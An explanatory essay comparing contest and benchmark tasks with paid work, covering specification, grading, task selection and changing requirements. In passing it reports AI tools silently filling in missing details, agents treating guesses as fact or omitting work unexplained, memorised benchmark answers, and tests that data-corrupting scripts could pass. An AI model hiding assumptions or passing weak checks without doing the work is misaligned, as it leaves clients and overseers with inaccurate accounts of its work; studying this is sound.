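# How contest and benchmark tasks differ from economically valuable work

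## Contest problems, benchmark tasks and paid work

A contest task is a problem set in a timed competition, with a complete statement and a fixed way of scoring answers. A benchmark task is one item in a standard test set that researchers use to compare AI models. Economically valuable work is any work that somebody will pay for, from a one-page translation to a career in hospital management. AI developers measure progress largely on contest and benchmark tasks, because they can run them thousands of times at little cost and compare models on the same scale. How well a test score predicts a model's performance on paid work depends on what the test and the work have in common.

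### Making a contest problem

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), first held in 1959, is the leading mathematics competition for school students. Contestants sit two papers on consecutive days, each with three problems and a limit of four and a half hours. Each problem is worth up to seven points, for a maximum score of 42. Under the IMO's *General Regulations*, every participating country except the host can submit up to six problems, which must be new to competitions and come with solutions. A committee in the host country draws up a secret shortlist. The jury, made up of the team leaders, then picks the six problems, settles the official wording, and approves the translations and marking schemes. Leaders must tell the jury if they know that their team is already familiar with a shortlisted problem. During the contest, students who find the wording unclear have half an hour to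 send the jury a written question.

Answers at the IMO are proofs, so people have to read them. Team leaders and a separate group of markers, the coordinators, independently assess each script against the agreed marking scheme and then settle on a score. Disputes can go to the jury. Partial progress can earn partial credit, but only a complete and correct argument earns full marks.

Computers mark the entries in programming contests. In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the main competition for university students, teams of three share one computer for five hours and write programs that must turn any permitted input into the right output. In *Guidelines for Producing a Programming Contest Problem Set*, Verhoeff, Furon and colleagues (2026) explain how judges should prepare the problems. Their ideal is a problem statement so complete that no team needs to ask for clarification.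 In one of their examples, from the 2024/2025 North America Championship, a point moves across a game board between a jagged floor and a jagged ceiling, and the program must find the lowest and highest places at which the point can reach the far side. The statement gives the permitted range of every number in the input. It also settles details that reasonable readers might interpret differently, such as by specifying that touching the ceiling counts as hitting it.

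One judge is responsible for each problem, but other judges must also solve it, at first without seeing the author's notes, and the finished solutions must cover at least two families of programming language. The judges also write deliberately slow solutions. They set the time limit between the running times of the slowest program they mean to accept and the fastest program they mean to reject, so they have already met the limit before any team sees it. Another program checks that the test inputs obey the rules in the statement. Verhoeff and colleagues see no use for a problem that no team can solve, since it could only measure how well teams recognise it and move on. They aim for a set in which at least one team solves each problem and no team solves them all.

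Good secret tests are hard to write. The large contest websites keep theirs private, so AI researchers have had to write substitutes. *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared four collections of these substitutes with the official verdicts on 195,988 human submissions to 7,538 problems. The substitutes agreed with the official judges on 73% to 81% of submissions and wrongly rejected 26% to 46% of the correct programs, often because a test input broke the problem's own rules, which can make a correct program crash. *AutoCode* proposes a method based on how human problem setters work. An AI model writes one program to reject illegal inputs, another to generate test cases meant to break faulty programs, and a third to check answers. This method agreed with the official judges 91% of the time.

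### Turning a repair into a benchmark task

For years, most reasoning benchmarks looked much like exams. In *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the typical task as text-only, easy to grade, and short enough for a human expert to finish in several hours. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) wanted tasks that were closer to a programmer's job but still easy to grade, so they built *SWE-bench* from repairs that programmers had already made.

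Jimenez and colleagues drew their tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers keep and share code. Users of a project report faults or ask for features in written "issues". A programmer offers a change as a "pull request", which the project's maintainers merge if they accept it. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular projects in the programming language Python. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. Then they ran the tests with and without each change, and kept only the cases where at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks, or about one pull request in forty.

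An AI system attempting one of these tasks receives the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and a copy of the code from before the fix, which averages about 438,000 lines. It does not receive the tests. Its edit counts as a success only if it makes the same failing tests pass as the human fix did, and the older tests, which check for damage to the rest of the code, still pass. The human fixes were mostly small, averaging 33 changed lines in one or two files. In the original experiment the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

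A fix that satisfied the maintainers can still make an unfair test question. In one task, a user of the software library scikit-learn reports that it ignores a setting called "copy" and asks whether they are missing something. To pass the hidden test, the code must warn that the setting will disappear in a later version, using the exact wording that the maintainers worked out in a discussion the AI system never sees. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) uses this case to explain why the company hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers assigned to each. They flagged 38.3% for an underspecified issue and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. One developer's serious objection was enough to flag a task, so both percentages are probably too high. OpenAI released 500 of the tasks that passed the screening as SWE-bench Verified, and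 for the next year and a half most AI developers reported their scores on that version.

By February 2026 the top score had reached 80.9%, and OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. First, engineers reviewed 138 tasks that one of its models, o3, did not reliably solve, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. The rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because the sample was chosen from o3's failures, but the faulty tasks, about 82 in all, make up 16% of the benchmark. Second, the models OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original human fixes or the exact text of some tasks, which means they had been trained on that material.

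### Four properties

Four properties make contest tasks easy to set and mark, and paid work may lack any of them. A task has a *complete specification* if its statement defines what counts as a finished and correct result. It is *self-contained* if it comes with everything needed to do it and doesn't depend on outside history, people or systems. It is *verifiable* if someone, or preferably a program, can check the result quickly and reliably. It has *guaranteed solvability* if someone knows before the work begins that it can be solved within the time and means allowed.

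A task can have one of these without the others. The scikit-learn task had an instant automatic check but a badly incomplete specification. An IMO problem is completely specified, but checking an answer takes trained readers, who sometimes have to settle disagreements about it.

| Task | Complete specification | Self-containment | Verifiability | Guaranteed solvability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad problem | Yes; a jury approves the wording and every translation | Yes; school mathematics, pen, ruler and compasses | High, but slow: trained people mark proofs against an agreed scheme | Yes; the proposer supplies a solution |
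| Programming-contest problem | Yes, down to the range of each input number | Yes | Very high: a program runs secret tests | Yes; several judges have solved it within the time limit |
| SWE-bench issue | Partial; a user's report, sometimes vague | Mostly; the code is there, the maintainers' discussion is not | Automatic, but some tests reject correct fixes | A human fix exists, though the issue text alone may not lead to one that passes |
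| Freelance project | Varies; a brief, with details left to messages or taste | Partial; the client's files, but seldom the client's reasons | The client's judgement, sometimes after rounds of revision | Likely, but nobody has shown it |
| Salaried job | Low; goals are broad and shift | Low; the work runs through colleagues, customers and old decisions | Low; results may take months and have many causes | None for the job as a whole |

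The last two rows describe common cases, and every column is a matter of degree. Some paid work has all four properties. A payroll clerk who applies published tax tables to a list of salaries has an exact rule and all the data, knows that an answer exists, and can have a colleague recompute it. Software offers larger examples. Epoch AI observed in May 2026 that AI systems seemed close to handling some very precisely specified programming projects that would take a person weeks.

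Contest setters can deliberately leave problems underspecified. *Probeable Problems for Beginner-Level Programming-with-AI Contests* (Pawagi and Kumar, 2024) describes a two-hour contest for computing students that did this. One problem asked for the position of the smallest positive number in a list. It did not specify what to return if the list had no positive number, or which position to choose if the smallest one appeared twice. Contestants had to notice the missing details, and could then query a program that gave the desired output for any input they tried. The tasks were elementary, and almost all the difficulty came from the missing details.

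### AI's contest record

In 2024 a Google DeepMind system solved four of the six IMO problems, enough for a silver medal. Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* notes that it needed two to three days of computation, while contestants had four and a half hours a paper. A year later Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported 35 points out of 42, a gold-medal score. The IMO's president confirmed Google DeepMind's result, according to Dawn (2025), and five human contestants scored full marks. In July 2026 models from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, scored 100%, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026). Seven of that year's 666 contestants also scored 100%, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

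Programming went the same way, slightly faster. The ICPC World Finals of September 2025 had twelve problems and more than 130 teams. OpenAI's system solved all twelve, which problem setters try to prevent, and Google DeepMind's solved ten. The best human team solved eleven. At the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the school-level equivalent, a system trained specially for such contests scored 535.4 points out of 600. The highest human score was 498.27, and a gold medal required 361.12. Ginsburg (2026) reports in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* that the system worked under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants.

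By the autumn of 2026, hard question-and-answer benchmarks had little left to measure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a new model, reports scores of 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The same model scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work. Scores on different tests are not directly comparable, but the model it replaced scored only 18.1% on AutomationBench while already scoring 83.0% on the FrontierMath problems.

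By the end of 2026, AI systems had outscored the best human contestants, proved famous open conjectures and earned their makers large revenues, but measured productivity gains across the economy were still small. The puzzle is why systems that do so well on some of the hardest problems people can set have so far changed total output so little.

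## How tasks are selected for tests

A selection effect may distort test scores. It arises when the tasks tested are not a fair sample of the tasks that matter. If AI does better on tasks that are convenient to test than on other work, its scores will overstate its usefulness, even if every item is sound and marked correctly.

Benchmark developers look for tasks that are inexpensive to grade, can be run repeatedly in isolation, and are slightly too hard for current models. There are good practical reasons for these criteria, but they exclude a lot of ordinary paid work, so benchmark tasks are not a random sample of it.

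### Cost, isolation and difficulty

Benchmark developers have to grade every answer from every model, including new models as they come out. In Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Tom Adamczewski, who builds benchmarks for the group, says human grading was long impractical because benchmarks had about a thousand items and human time was too expensive. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) says that tests that must run automatically, quickly and regularly can only use "clean", close-ended tasks. It compares this to searching under a streetlight because the light is good there, when what people want may be somewhere else.

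He also gave AI systems three tasks from his own job and judged the results himself. One task was to write an article for the newsletter. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model of the time, received about forty comments over two rounds of feedback, and he still preferred to start again from scratch. These results are closer to what an employer wants to know than a benchmark score is, but they rest on one person's taste and three tasks. Repeating the test for each new model would take him up to an hour per task.

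How hard a task is to grade affects whether it is chosen, even when people do the grading. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three tests of paid work outside programming. For one, the Remote Labor Index, the developers collected real freelance projects but kept only those whose results a rater could judge by looking or listening. The index therefore leans heavily towards animation, product design and other multimedia work.

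Isolating tasks from other people and the outside world makes results comparable, because every model starts from the same position. If models could ask a colleague questions, they might get different answers. In all three tests that Brand and Burnham reviewed, the model receives one fixed set of instructions, works alone, and submits one set of outputs. Tasks that depend on the outside world also become outdated. One of the three tests, OpenAI's GDPval, lets models search the web, and by February 2026 some of the pages its tasks relied on had become inaccessible. About 5% of its tasks were set at a date that had since passed, such as one that asked for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025.

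A test also has to be hard enough to separate one model from another. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes half the time. In January 2026 one of that work's main authors wrote that METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly makes tasks that models can't yet do but might manage in one or two years. He acknowledged that this could bias the selection, even though METR tries to make its tasks equally fair to people and models. He also described a trade-off between realism, variety, and the costs of building and running a task.

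Developers had little reason to build tests that represented whole jobs while models were too weak to do them. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, says in the podcast that people could learn only so much about such models from benchmarks. In his account, few developers around 2019 tried to match their tests to the tasks they cared about, and many simply collected things that AI systems couldn't do. Success on such a test showed little beyond its niche. Burnham thinks the prominent benchmarks have since become much more meaningful. Adamczewski is less satisfied. He says that in 2020 he would have expected AI that could answer graduate-level science questions to affect the economy much more than it did, and he suspects that long, complex work is inherently hard to turn into a benchmark.

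### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a company has 1,000 tasks, and a program could grade 300 of them. AI completes 80% of the gradable tasks, or 240, and 30% of the other 700, or 210. AI would score 80% on a test made from the gradable tasks, although it completes only 45% of all the company's tasks (450 out of 1,000).

In general, if *g* is the share of tasks that are gradable, *p* is AI's success rate on them and *q* is its success rate on the rest, the true rate is *gp* + (1 − *g*)*q*. The test overstates it by

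(1 − *g*)(*p* − *q*),

which in this case is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35 percentage points. The error depends on both how much work the test leaves out and how differently AI performs on it. A test that covers only a sliver of the company's work will still give the right answer if AI does equally well on the rest. Low coverage alone is therefore not evidence that a score is too high.

Selecting hard tasks, by contrast, lowers scores, at least at first. Suppose the developers drop the 240 gradable tasks that AI already completes and keep the 60 it fails. The current model now scores 0%, although it can still do 45% of the company's work. The next model solves 45 of the 60 and is otherwise no better. It scores 75%, but the share of the company's work it can do has risen only from 45% to 49.5%. This is an extreme case, because real improvements usually extend to other tasks, but it shows how a benchmark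 score can rise sharply while the amount of work AI can do barely changes.

How much performance differs between kinds of work has to be measured, and the differences can be very large. METR originally measured time horizons mostly on software and research tasks. When it applied the same method to other kinds of work, it found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. Models have improved since then, but a test developer who had started with office software would have published a very different headline result.

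### Which occupations the tests cover

Two studies in 2026 compared benchmarks with the American labour market using O*NET, a US government database of occupations and the tasks that make up each one. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that act over many steps with tools such as a browser or files. To save money, the researchers took a varied sample of 10,288 of the benchmarks' 72,342 tasks and had a language model match each one to the 1,016 occupations in O*NET. Two people checked 90 of the matches and agreed with the model about 90% of the time.

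Most of the benchmark tasks belonged to computing and mathematics, a field that employs 7.6% of American workers. Some neglected fields also run largely on computers, so physical work can't explain the whole imbalance. The researchers estimate that 88% of management work is digital, but only 1.4% of the benchmark examples involved management. Many tasks tested skills in finding information or working with computers, but very few tested skills in dealing with other people, which is part of nearly every job.

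Wang and colleagues blame "methodological convenience", meaning that developers favour fields where tasks are easy to specify and results are easy to verify. The pattern fits that explanation, but the study doesn't establish it because they did not measure how easy each field's work is to grade. Programmers build most of these tests and may simply have started with the work they know. As the researchers point out, software skills are useful in many other fields, so some extra attention to programming is reasonable.

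Mercor, a company that sells evaluation work to AI developers, made a more detailed map, *A benchmark map of the US economy*, which covered 29 benchmarks as of October 2026. Mercor had a language model match the benchmarks' prompts to 18,797 O*NET tasks, and counted a task as covered if at least five prompts matched it. About 5% of the tasks (924) were covered, spread over 208 of 923 occupations. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage, using another language model's estimates of how long people spend on each task.

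Mercor sells tests, so it has an interest in finding that there aren't enough of them, and some of the benchmarks in the index are its own. But it is open about why its figures are provisional. Any benchmarks missing from its list make coverage look too low. Mercor also left out tests that leading models had already mastered, and limited how many it took from each field, which particularly reduces the count for software. The list of occupations also includes a lot of physical work, which no agent confined to a computer could attempt.

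The results depend heavily on what counts as coverage:

| Field | Digital share of the work (Wang and colleagues) | Share of benchmark examples (Wang and colleagues) | Occupations covered (Mercor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% | 21 of 56 |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% | 5 of 7 |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% | 19 of 56 |

Law looks almost uncovered in Wang and colleagues' study but well covered in Mercor's. Mercor's list includes its own APEX tests, some of which consist of legal work, and Mercor counts an occupation as covered once one of its tasks has five matching prompts. The studies' findings also seem to conflict on whether benchmarks focus on economically valuable work. Wang and colleagues conclude that they mostly don't, because management is so valuable and so neglected. Mercor found that benchmarks were more likely to cover a task if the people in that occupation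 earned more in total. For example, its list covered lawyers' tasks heavily but included very little of the work of legal secretaries and court clerks, which is similarly exposed to AI. Both findings can be true because Mercor chose benchmarks partly for their economic realism, so its list leaves out many of the tests that make the wider collection so uneven.

### Should tests follow GDP?

AI can do 45% of the invented company's tasks if every task counts equally. If each of the 700 ungradable tasks takes twice as long as a gradable one, AI can do only about 39% of the work measured in hours. Anyone designing a test to represent the economy has to choose how to weight tasks, whether by hours, wages or contribution to GDP. For GDPval, OpenAI started with the nine industries that contribute most to American GDP, then picked 44 largely digital occupations and had experts write 30 tasks for each.

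In *GDPx*, written for SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) call it "a mistake" to base a general test on shares of GDP or on O*NET. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where the most capable models pay for themselves many times over, and they argue that anyone tracking those models should test them there. Their benchmark covers eleven domains, including chip design, cybersecurity, finance, law and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance.

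This is a sensible way to compare models for the customers likely to spend the most on them. It's less useful for finding out how AI will affect the whole economy, because the domains were chosen by assuming where the effects will be. If models became good at handling insurance claims, GDPx wouldn't show it. Its developers also sought out tasks that leading models usually fail, so the best model's score of 12% doesn't mean that AI can do 12% of the work in those fields.

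Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) takes a position in between, recommending that testers guess which capabilities might unlock the next large economic effect and test those. Its suggestions include work in which AI has had little success so far, such as guiding a less-skilled technician through the repair of a factory machine. Such a test could detect a change that doesn't yet show in revenue.

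The choice of weights may matter less for ranking models than for estimating how much work they can do. *ORQA* (Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj, 2026) tested 15 models on professional knowledge from 116 occupations. Weighting the occupations by their total wages hardly changed the ranking, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers had already used total wages to decide how many questions each broad job group would get. Scores varied widely between groups. The leading models correctly answered about 78% to 80% of the questions for healthcare practitioners, but only 36% to 43% of those for office and administrative jobs. A different mix of jobs could therefore produce quite a different average score.

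### Covering an occupation and representing its work

A set of tests can leave out an occupation, or include it but simplify the work. Adding occupations fixes only the first problem. ORQA covers all 21 major job groups in its classification, which is unusually broad, but it mostly uses multiple-choice questions. One asks how much anaesthetic gas a veterinarian may allow in the air during an operation on a large animal. A vet should know this, but answering correctly doesn't show that a model can plan an operation or deal with the animal's owner.

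Wang and colleagues also distinguish work that is merely relevant to a job from work that represents it. Only 8.5% of the benchmark tasks they analysed drew on more than three occupational fields, and 27% needed only one skill. Brand and Burnham found that even the three tests designed around economic value separated each task from the policies, processes and strategy of the business it belonged to. They still expect usefulness to rise with scores on these tests, mainly as workers hand over individual tasks and spend more time planning and checking.

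Burnham says in the Epoch AI podcast that a good score shows that a model can do tasks similar to those in the benchmark, and that any further conclusion needs its own support. Adamczewski replies that it's hard to say which tasks count as similar, and that people will generalise further anyway.

In *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) propose a more exact procedure, in which benchmark developers record four things: the work activity the test represents, the conditions under which the model does it, the product the next person or system needs, and the parts of that product the grading checks. Anyone can then compare what the task requires with what the score measures. If the grading misses something that the task or the benchmark's claims require, they call it an evaluation gap, and the developers should add a check or claim less. If the missing element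 belongs only to the wider job, they call it a scope boundary. The score is still valid for what the benchmark claims to measure, but it is not evidence about the rest of the job.

One of their examples is a task from APEX-SWE, a Mercor benchmark for software engineering, to write a script that uploads a given file of user records to a storage service. Six tests check, for example, whether the script runs and whether a non-empty file in the right format arrives in the right place, but none compares the uploaded records with the originals. Hua and colleagues wrote one script that uploaded five made-up users, another that uploaded only the first record, and a third that scrambled every email address. All three passed the six tests but failed once the researchers added one line comparing the records. The researchers then audited the 25 public tasks of this type and found 13 in which a program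 could corrupt the source data and still pass.

Their GDPval example contains both kinds of omission. The task is to design a tool to assess the risks posed by federal grant applicants. The instructions require the tool to work for every type of applicant, but the published marking scheme doesn't check this, which is an evaluation gap. In a real grants office, somebody would also have to approve the tool and file it for later audits. GDPval never claimed to test those steps, so they fall outside its scope. A high mark for the tool is therefore no evidence that a model could run the grant review.

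## Specification: complete questions, ambiguous goals and changing requirements

A task's specification is complete if two competent people could use it to judge any proposed result and always agree, without consulting whoever set the task. Few everyday requests meet that standard, even small ones. Pawagi and Kumar made beginners' programming problems incomplete by removing the meaning of a term, the right response to an unusual input, the form of the answer, or the rule for breaking ties. One problem asked about palindromes, which read the same backwards, but didn't specify that "race car" should count despite the space. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, still wrote a program from a shortened statement, filling in the missing details without flagging them.

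### Ill-structured and wicked problems

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, listed six conditions for calling a problem "well structured":

1. There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a machine could apply it.
2. The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state in between.
3. The solver can also represent every move worth considering, including moves that the rules forbid.
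4. Anything the solver might learn about the problem fits into such a representation.
5. If solving the problem means acting on the outside world, the representation predicts the effects with complete accuracy.
6. All of this takes only a practical amount of computation and searching.

An ill-structured problem fails to meet some of these conditions, so the difference between well-structured and ill-structured problems is a matter of degree. The conditions cover more than specification, since the first also requires an automatic check and the fifth requires a predictable world.

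The task of proving a theorem is completely specified, and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language. Simon still hesitated to call theorem proving well structured, because a mathematician may find the proof through an analogy that nobody listed in advance. Proving a famous conjecture can therefore require a great deal of invention even though it is clear what would count as an answer. AI's recent proofs are strong evidence that it is capable of such invention, but they provide little evidence of how it copes with an unclear goal.

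Simon's example of an ill-structured problem is designing a house. The client mentions the size of the family and a budget, and the architect supplies most of the other requirements while working. When planning the heating, for instance, the architect remembers to find out how cold the winters get and how much heat the walls lose. The job gradually breaks up into smaller problems that are each fairly well structured, although the whole never is. Simon thought that problems from the world typically start out ill structured and become well structured only as somebody prepares them for solving. With this method, a later decision can undo something the architect had already got right, and some requirements may never come to mind.

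Although much of the work lies in giving a problem its structure, Simon argued that solving it afterwards is not trivial. Otherwise, only the first of a series of similar tasks would give anyone trouble. He also saw no reason to think that AI would need wholly new methods for ill-structured problems. In *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited*, Reed (2016) reviewed four decades of later research and supported Simon's view that the same principles apply to all problems, though they apply differently as the structure weakens.

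Horst Rittel, a design theorist, and Melvin Webber, a city planner, were less hopeful. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, also published in 1973, they described "wicked" problems, such as urban poverty, which have no definitive statement. The way someone explains such a problem partly determines the remedy, so a person who blames poverty on poor schooling will favour a different remedy from one who blames it on ill health. Planners never reach a point where the problem is solved; they stop when they run out of time, money or patience. Each attempt also changes the situation, so they can't run a harmless trial first. An architect and a client can usually agree on a house in the end, but the people affected by a wicked problem disagree about what would be an improvement, and more work by the planner may not settle it. Most paid tasks are much less difficult in these ways, but some,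 such as reorganising a hospital, share many of the same problems.

### Vague, undiscovered and changing goals

Suppose the sales director of a chain of shops asks an analyst for a report. The specification could be incomplete in three different ways.

**The goal is vague.** The director asks for a list of the chain's best customers. She means the most profitable ones, but the analyst ranks them by spending. She knew what she wanted, so the analyst could have found out by asking her what she meant by "best".

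**The client doesn't yet know the goal.** The director asks why sales fell in the spring. When she sees a first draft, broken down by shop, she realises that she really has to decide whether to close two of them, so the report also needs rents and staff costs. The analyst could not have learned this by asking at the start, because the director worked it out later with the help of the draft.

**The goal changes.** The analyst is halfway through when the finance department decides that sales figures must exclude refunds. Although the original request was clear and the work so far was correct, the analyst now has to redo the totals without introducing errors into the parts that are still right.

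A worker who is good at spotting ambiguous words may be poor at revising half-finished work, so it's worth testing these cases separately. Goals that clients have not worked out are the hardest to test, because somebody has to write down the correct answer in advance. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a set of 50 tax assignments written by tax experts, comes close to testing them. In one, a client who has moved out of her flat asks whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. She would keep a large tax break on either date but lose it if the sale slipped past August 2027, which she doesn't know to ask about. Anthropic's Opus model noticed this deadline in all five attempts, and OpenAI's Astra model in none.

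The best model passed only 10.8% of the tax assignments, where a pass required meeting at least 95% of the marking criteria. Long calculations, conflicting records and the strict pass mark also contributed to this result, so it doesn't isolate the effect of unasked questions. Surge AI sells data and evaluation services to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in hard tests.

### Repair requests as test questions

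Benchmark developers who start from real work soon run into vague specifications. In 2024 OpenAI paid developers to screen SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks with hidden tests, for unclear issues and unfair tests. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks that passed this screening, but many still had faults. In a 2026 audit, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found material faults in 59.4% of these tasks, and most of the faulty tasks fell into two groups.

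In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required details of one particular solution. One task is to change a tool that draws diagrams of Python code so that it takes account of programmers' notes about data types. The tests load a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide because they checked behaviour that wasn't described in the issue. In one case, the maintainers of a mathematics library had fixed three problems in a single change. The task description covered only one of them, but the tests covered all three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

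GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the tests required a setting that the issue did not clearly specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software, so its success on that task was evidence of memory rather than skill in interpreting a request.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the top score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A second audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, led the company to withdraw the recommendation. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, and a separate team of software engineers judged 249 broken. From these results, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark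 was faulty. Some tasks had tests that were too loose rather than too narrow, so incomplete fixes could pass.

OpenAI attributes the problem to how the issues, code and tests were written. Programmers produced them while working together, often through long discussions, and the three don't always match once someone turns them into an isolated task. The maintainers didn't need a complete written specification because they could talk to one another. OpenAI's reviewers distinguished ambiguity that a programmer could resolve by reading the surrounding code from details that nobody could reasonably infer.

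Tests that are too narrow or too wide lower scores by rejecting correct work, so they can't explain why a high-scoring model might disappoint an employer. But when developers remove unclear tasks to make a benchmark fair, they also remove a normal part of the job. The score then measures performance on requests that somebody has already clarified.

### Giving the same information in pieces

Researchers can measure how much clear instructions help by making a complete task less clear in a controlled way. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 benchmark instructions into pieces. In one, the model had to work out how long a boy would need to collect 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message contained only the question of how long it would be before he was ready for a snowball fight, and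 each later message added at most one fact. A language model simulated the user. Fifteen models attempted each instruction ten times in each format, producing more than 200,000 conversations.

Scores were on average 39% lower when the information came in pieces. GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models tested, fell from 96.6% to 72.6% at writing code and from 93.0% to 46.0% at database queries. When models received all the pieces at once as a list, they scored about 95% as well as on the original instructions, so the rewording was not the main cause. In conversation, they tended to answer too early, invent the missing facts, and build on their own mistakes. Their best attempts were only slightly worse than with full instructions, but the gap between good and bad attempts more than doubled.

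Repeating the facts helped somewhat. Across four of the six kinds of task, GPT-4o averaged 93.0% on the original instructions and 59.1% in conversation. A final message restating everything raised the conversation average to 76.6%, recovering about half of the loss. Restating all the earlier facts at every turn is more practical, because nobody knows in advance which message will be the last, but it raised the average only to 65.3%.

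These models are old now and worked without tools. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite with newer models and larger jobs. It used 61 programming tasks with two to eight stages each. In one, the user of a drawing program first wants a menu that creates connected shapes, and later wants the connecting lines to reroute when somebody drags a shape. Twelve models attempted every task under three conditions. They completed 40.3% when the user gave all the requirements at the start, 51.6% when the user gave them in stages, and 64.1% when the user also reported faults along the way.

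The difference probably lies in the tasks. Nobody can correctly answer the first message about the snowball fight, but each request in the drawing program is a sensible job on its own. The agents also got a new working session for every request, so some of the improvement may come from extra effort rather than the gradual instructions. Still, the result shows that starting without a full specification need not hurt performance, as long as each request is clear enough to act on.

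### Keeping earlier work intact

In Feng and colleagues' staged tasks, agents usually understood a new request. When a requirement contained information they could not have had earlier, they got the new behaviour working at the first attempt 77.3% of the time. They were much worse at keeping all the requirements working together. When a stage failed its checks, they fully repaired it within two rounds of correction only 15.4% of the time. Of the requirements that had been working, 11.4% failed at a later check. Simon's architect faces the same difficulty when a new decision undoes an old one.

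*EvoCode-Bench* (2026) roughly measures how much an agent's own earlier work holds it back. Its 26 programming tasks run for 5 to 15 rounds, with new requirements in each. The best of 13 agents scored 78.9% when it started each round from a correct solution to the earlier ones, but 44.0% when it had to build on its own code. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because a run stops once the agent fails, but an employer has a similar problem if software breaks partway through a project.

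Changes can also arrive during a task. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) paused agents partway through software repairs, saved the exact state of the work, and continued from it twice, once with a change and once without. All 17 systems did worse with the change. GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell from 67.35% to 24.79%.

Most of that fall has little to do with changing goals. Nine of the twelve kinds of change affected files, tools, running programs or the available evidence, and only three involved a new constraint, corrective feedback or a revised goal. The changed runs also had to pass extra checks, such as whether the agent had rechecked the current state before finishing. The results for a newly revealed requirement are more relevant, and they are also poor. Thirteen of the 17 systems never earned credit for succeeding both with and without the change, and the best, Anthropic's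 Claude Fable 5.1, did so 16.2% of the time.

Huang and colleagues tried to help five of the systems by announcing the change, then also showing them the current state of the work, and finally deleting the conversation from before the change. Deleting the old conversation added the largest gain for four of the five. That fits the snowball experiment, in which models relied too heavily on what they had already said. Even with all three measures, no system succeeded in more than 18% of the paired runs.

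### Asking and guessing

A human worker who gets an unclear request can ask what it means or infer what the client probably wants, and an AI agent could do the same. *AgentHabit* (2026), which classifies agents' behaviour on everyday tasks, lists several possible responses to missing information. An agent can ask and wait, ask while carrying on, or go ahead and say what it has assumed. It can also treat its assumption as fact, or leave out part of the work without explanation. A client can check a stated assumption quickly, but may not discover an unstated one until much later.

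*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents notice missing information. The researchers had a language model shorten the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, mostly by removing technical details such as error messages. Each agent received either the full or the shortened version of an issue and could question a simulated user who had the full text. The researchers also varied how strongly the instructions encouraged the agent to ask questions. The table shows the share of shortened issues on which the agent failed to ask and the share of full issues on which it asked needlessly.

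| Model | Failed to ask, neutral instructions | Failed to ask, strong encouragement | Asked needlessly, strong encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 66% | 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 came close to asking questions when needed and not otherwise. Llama 3.1 asked about nearly everything when encouraged to ask, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked.

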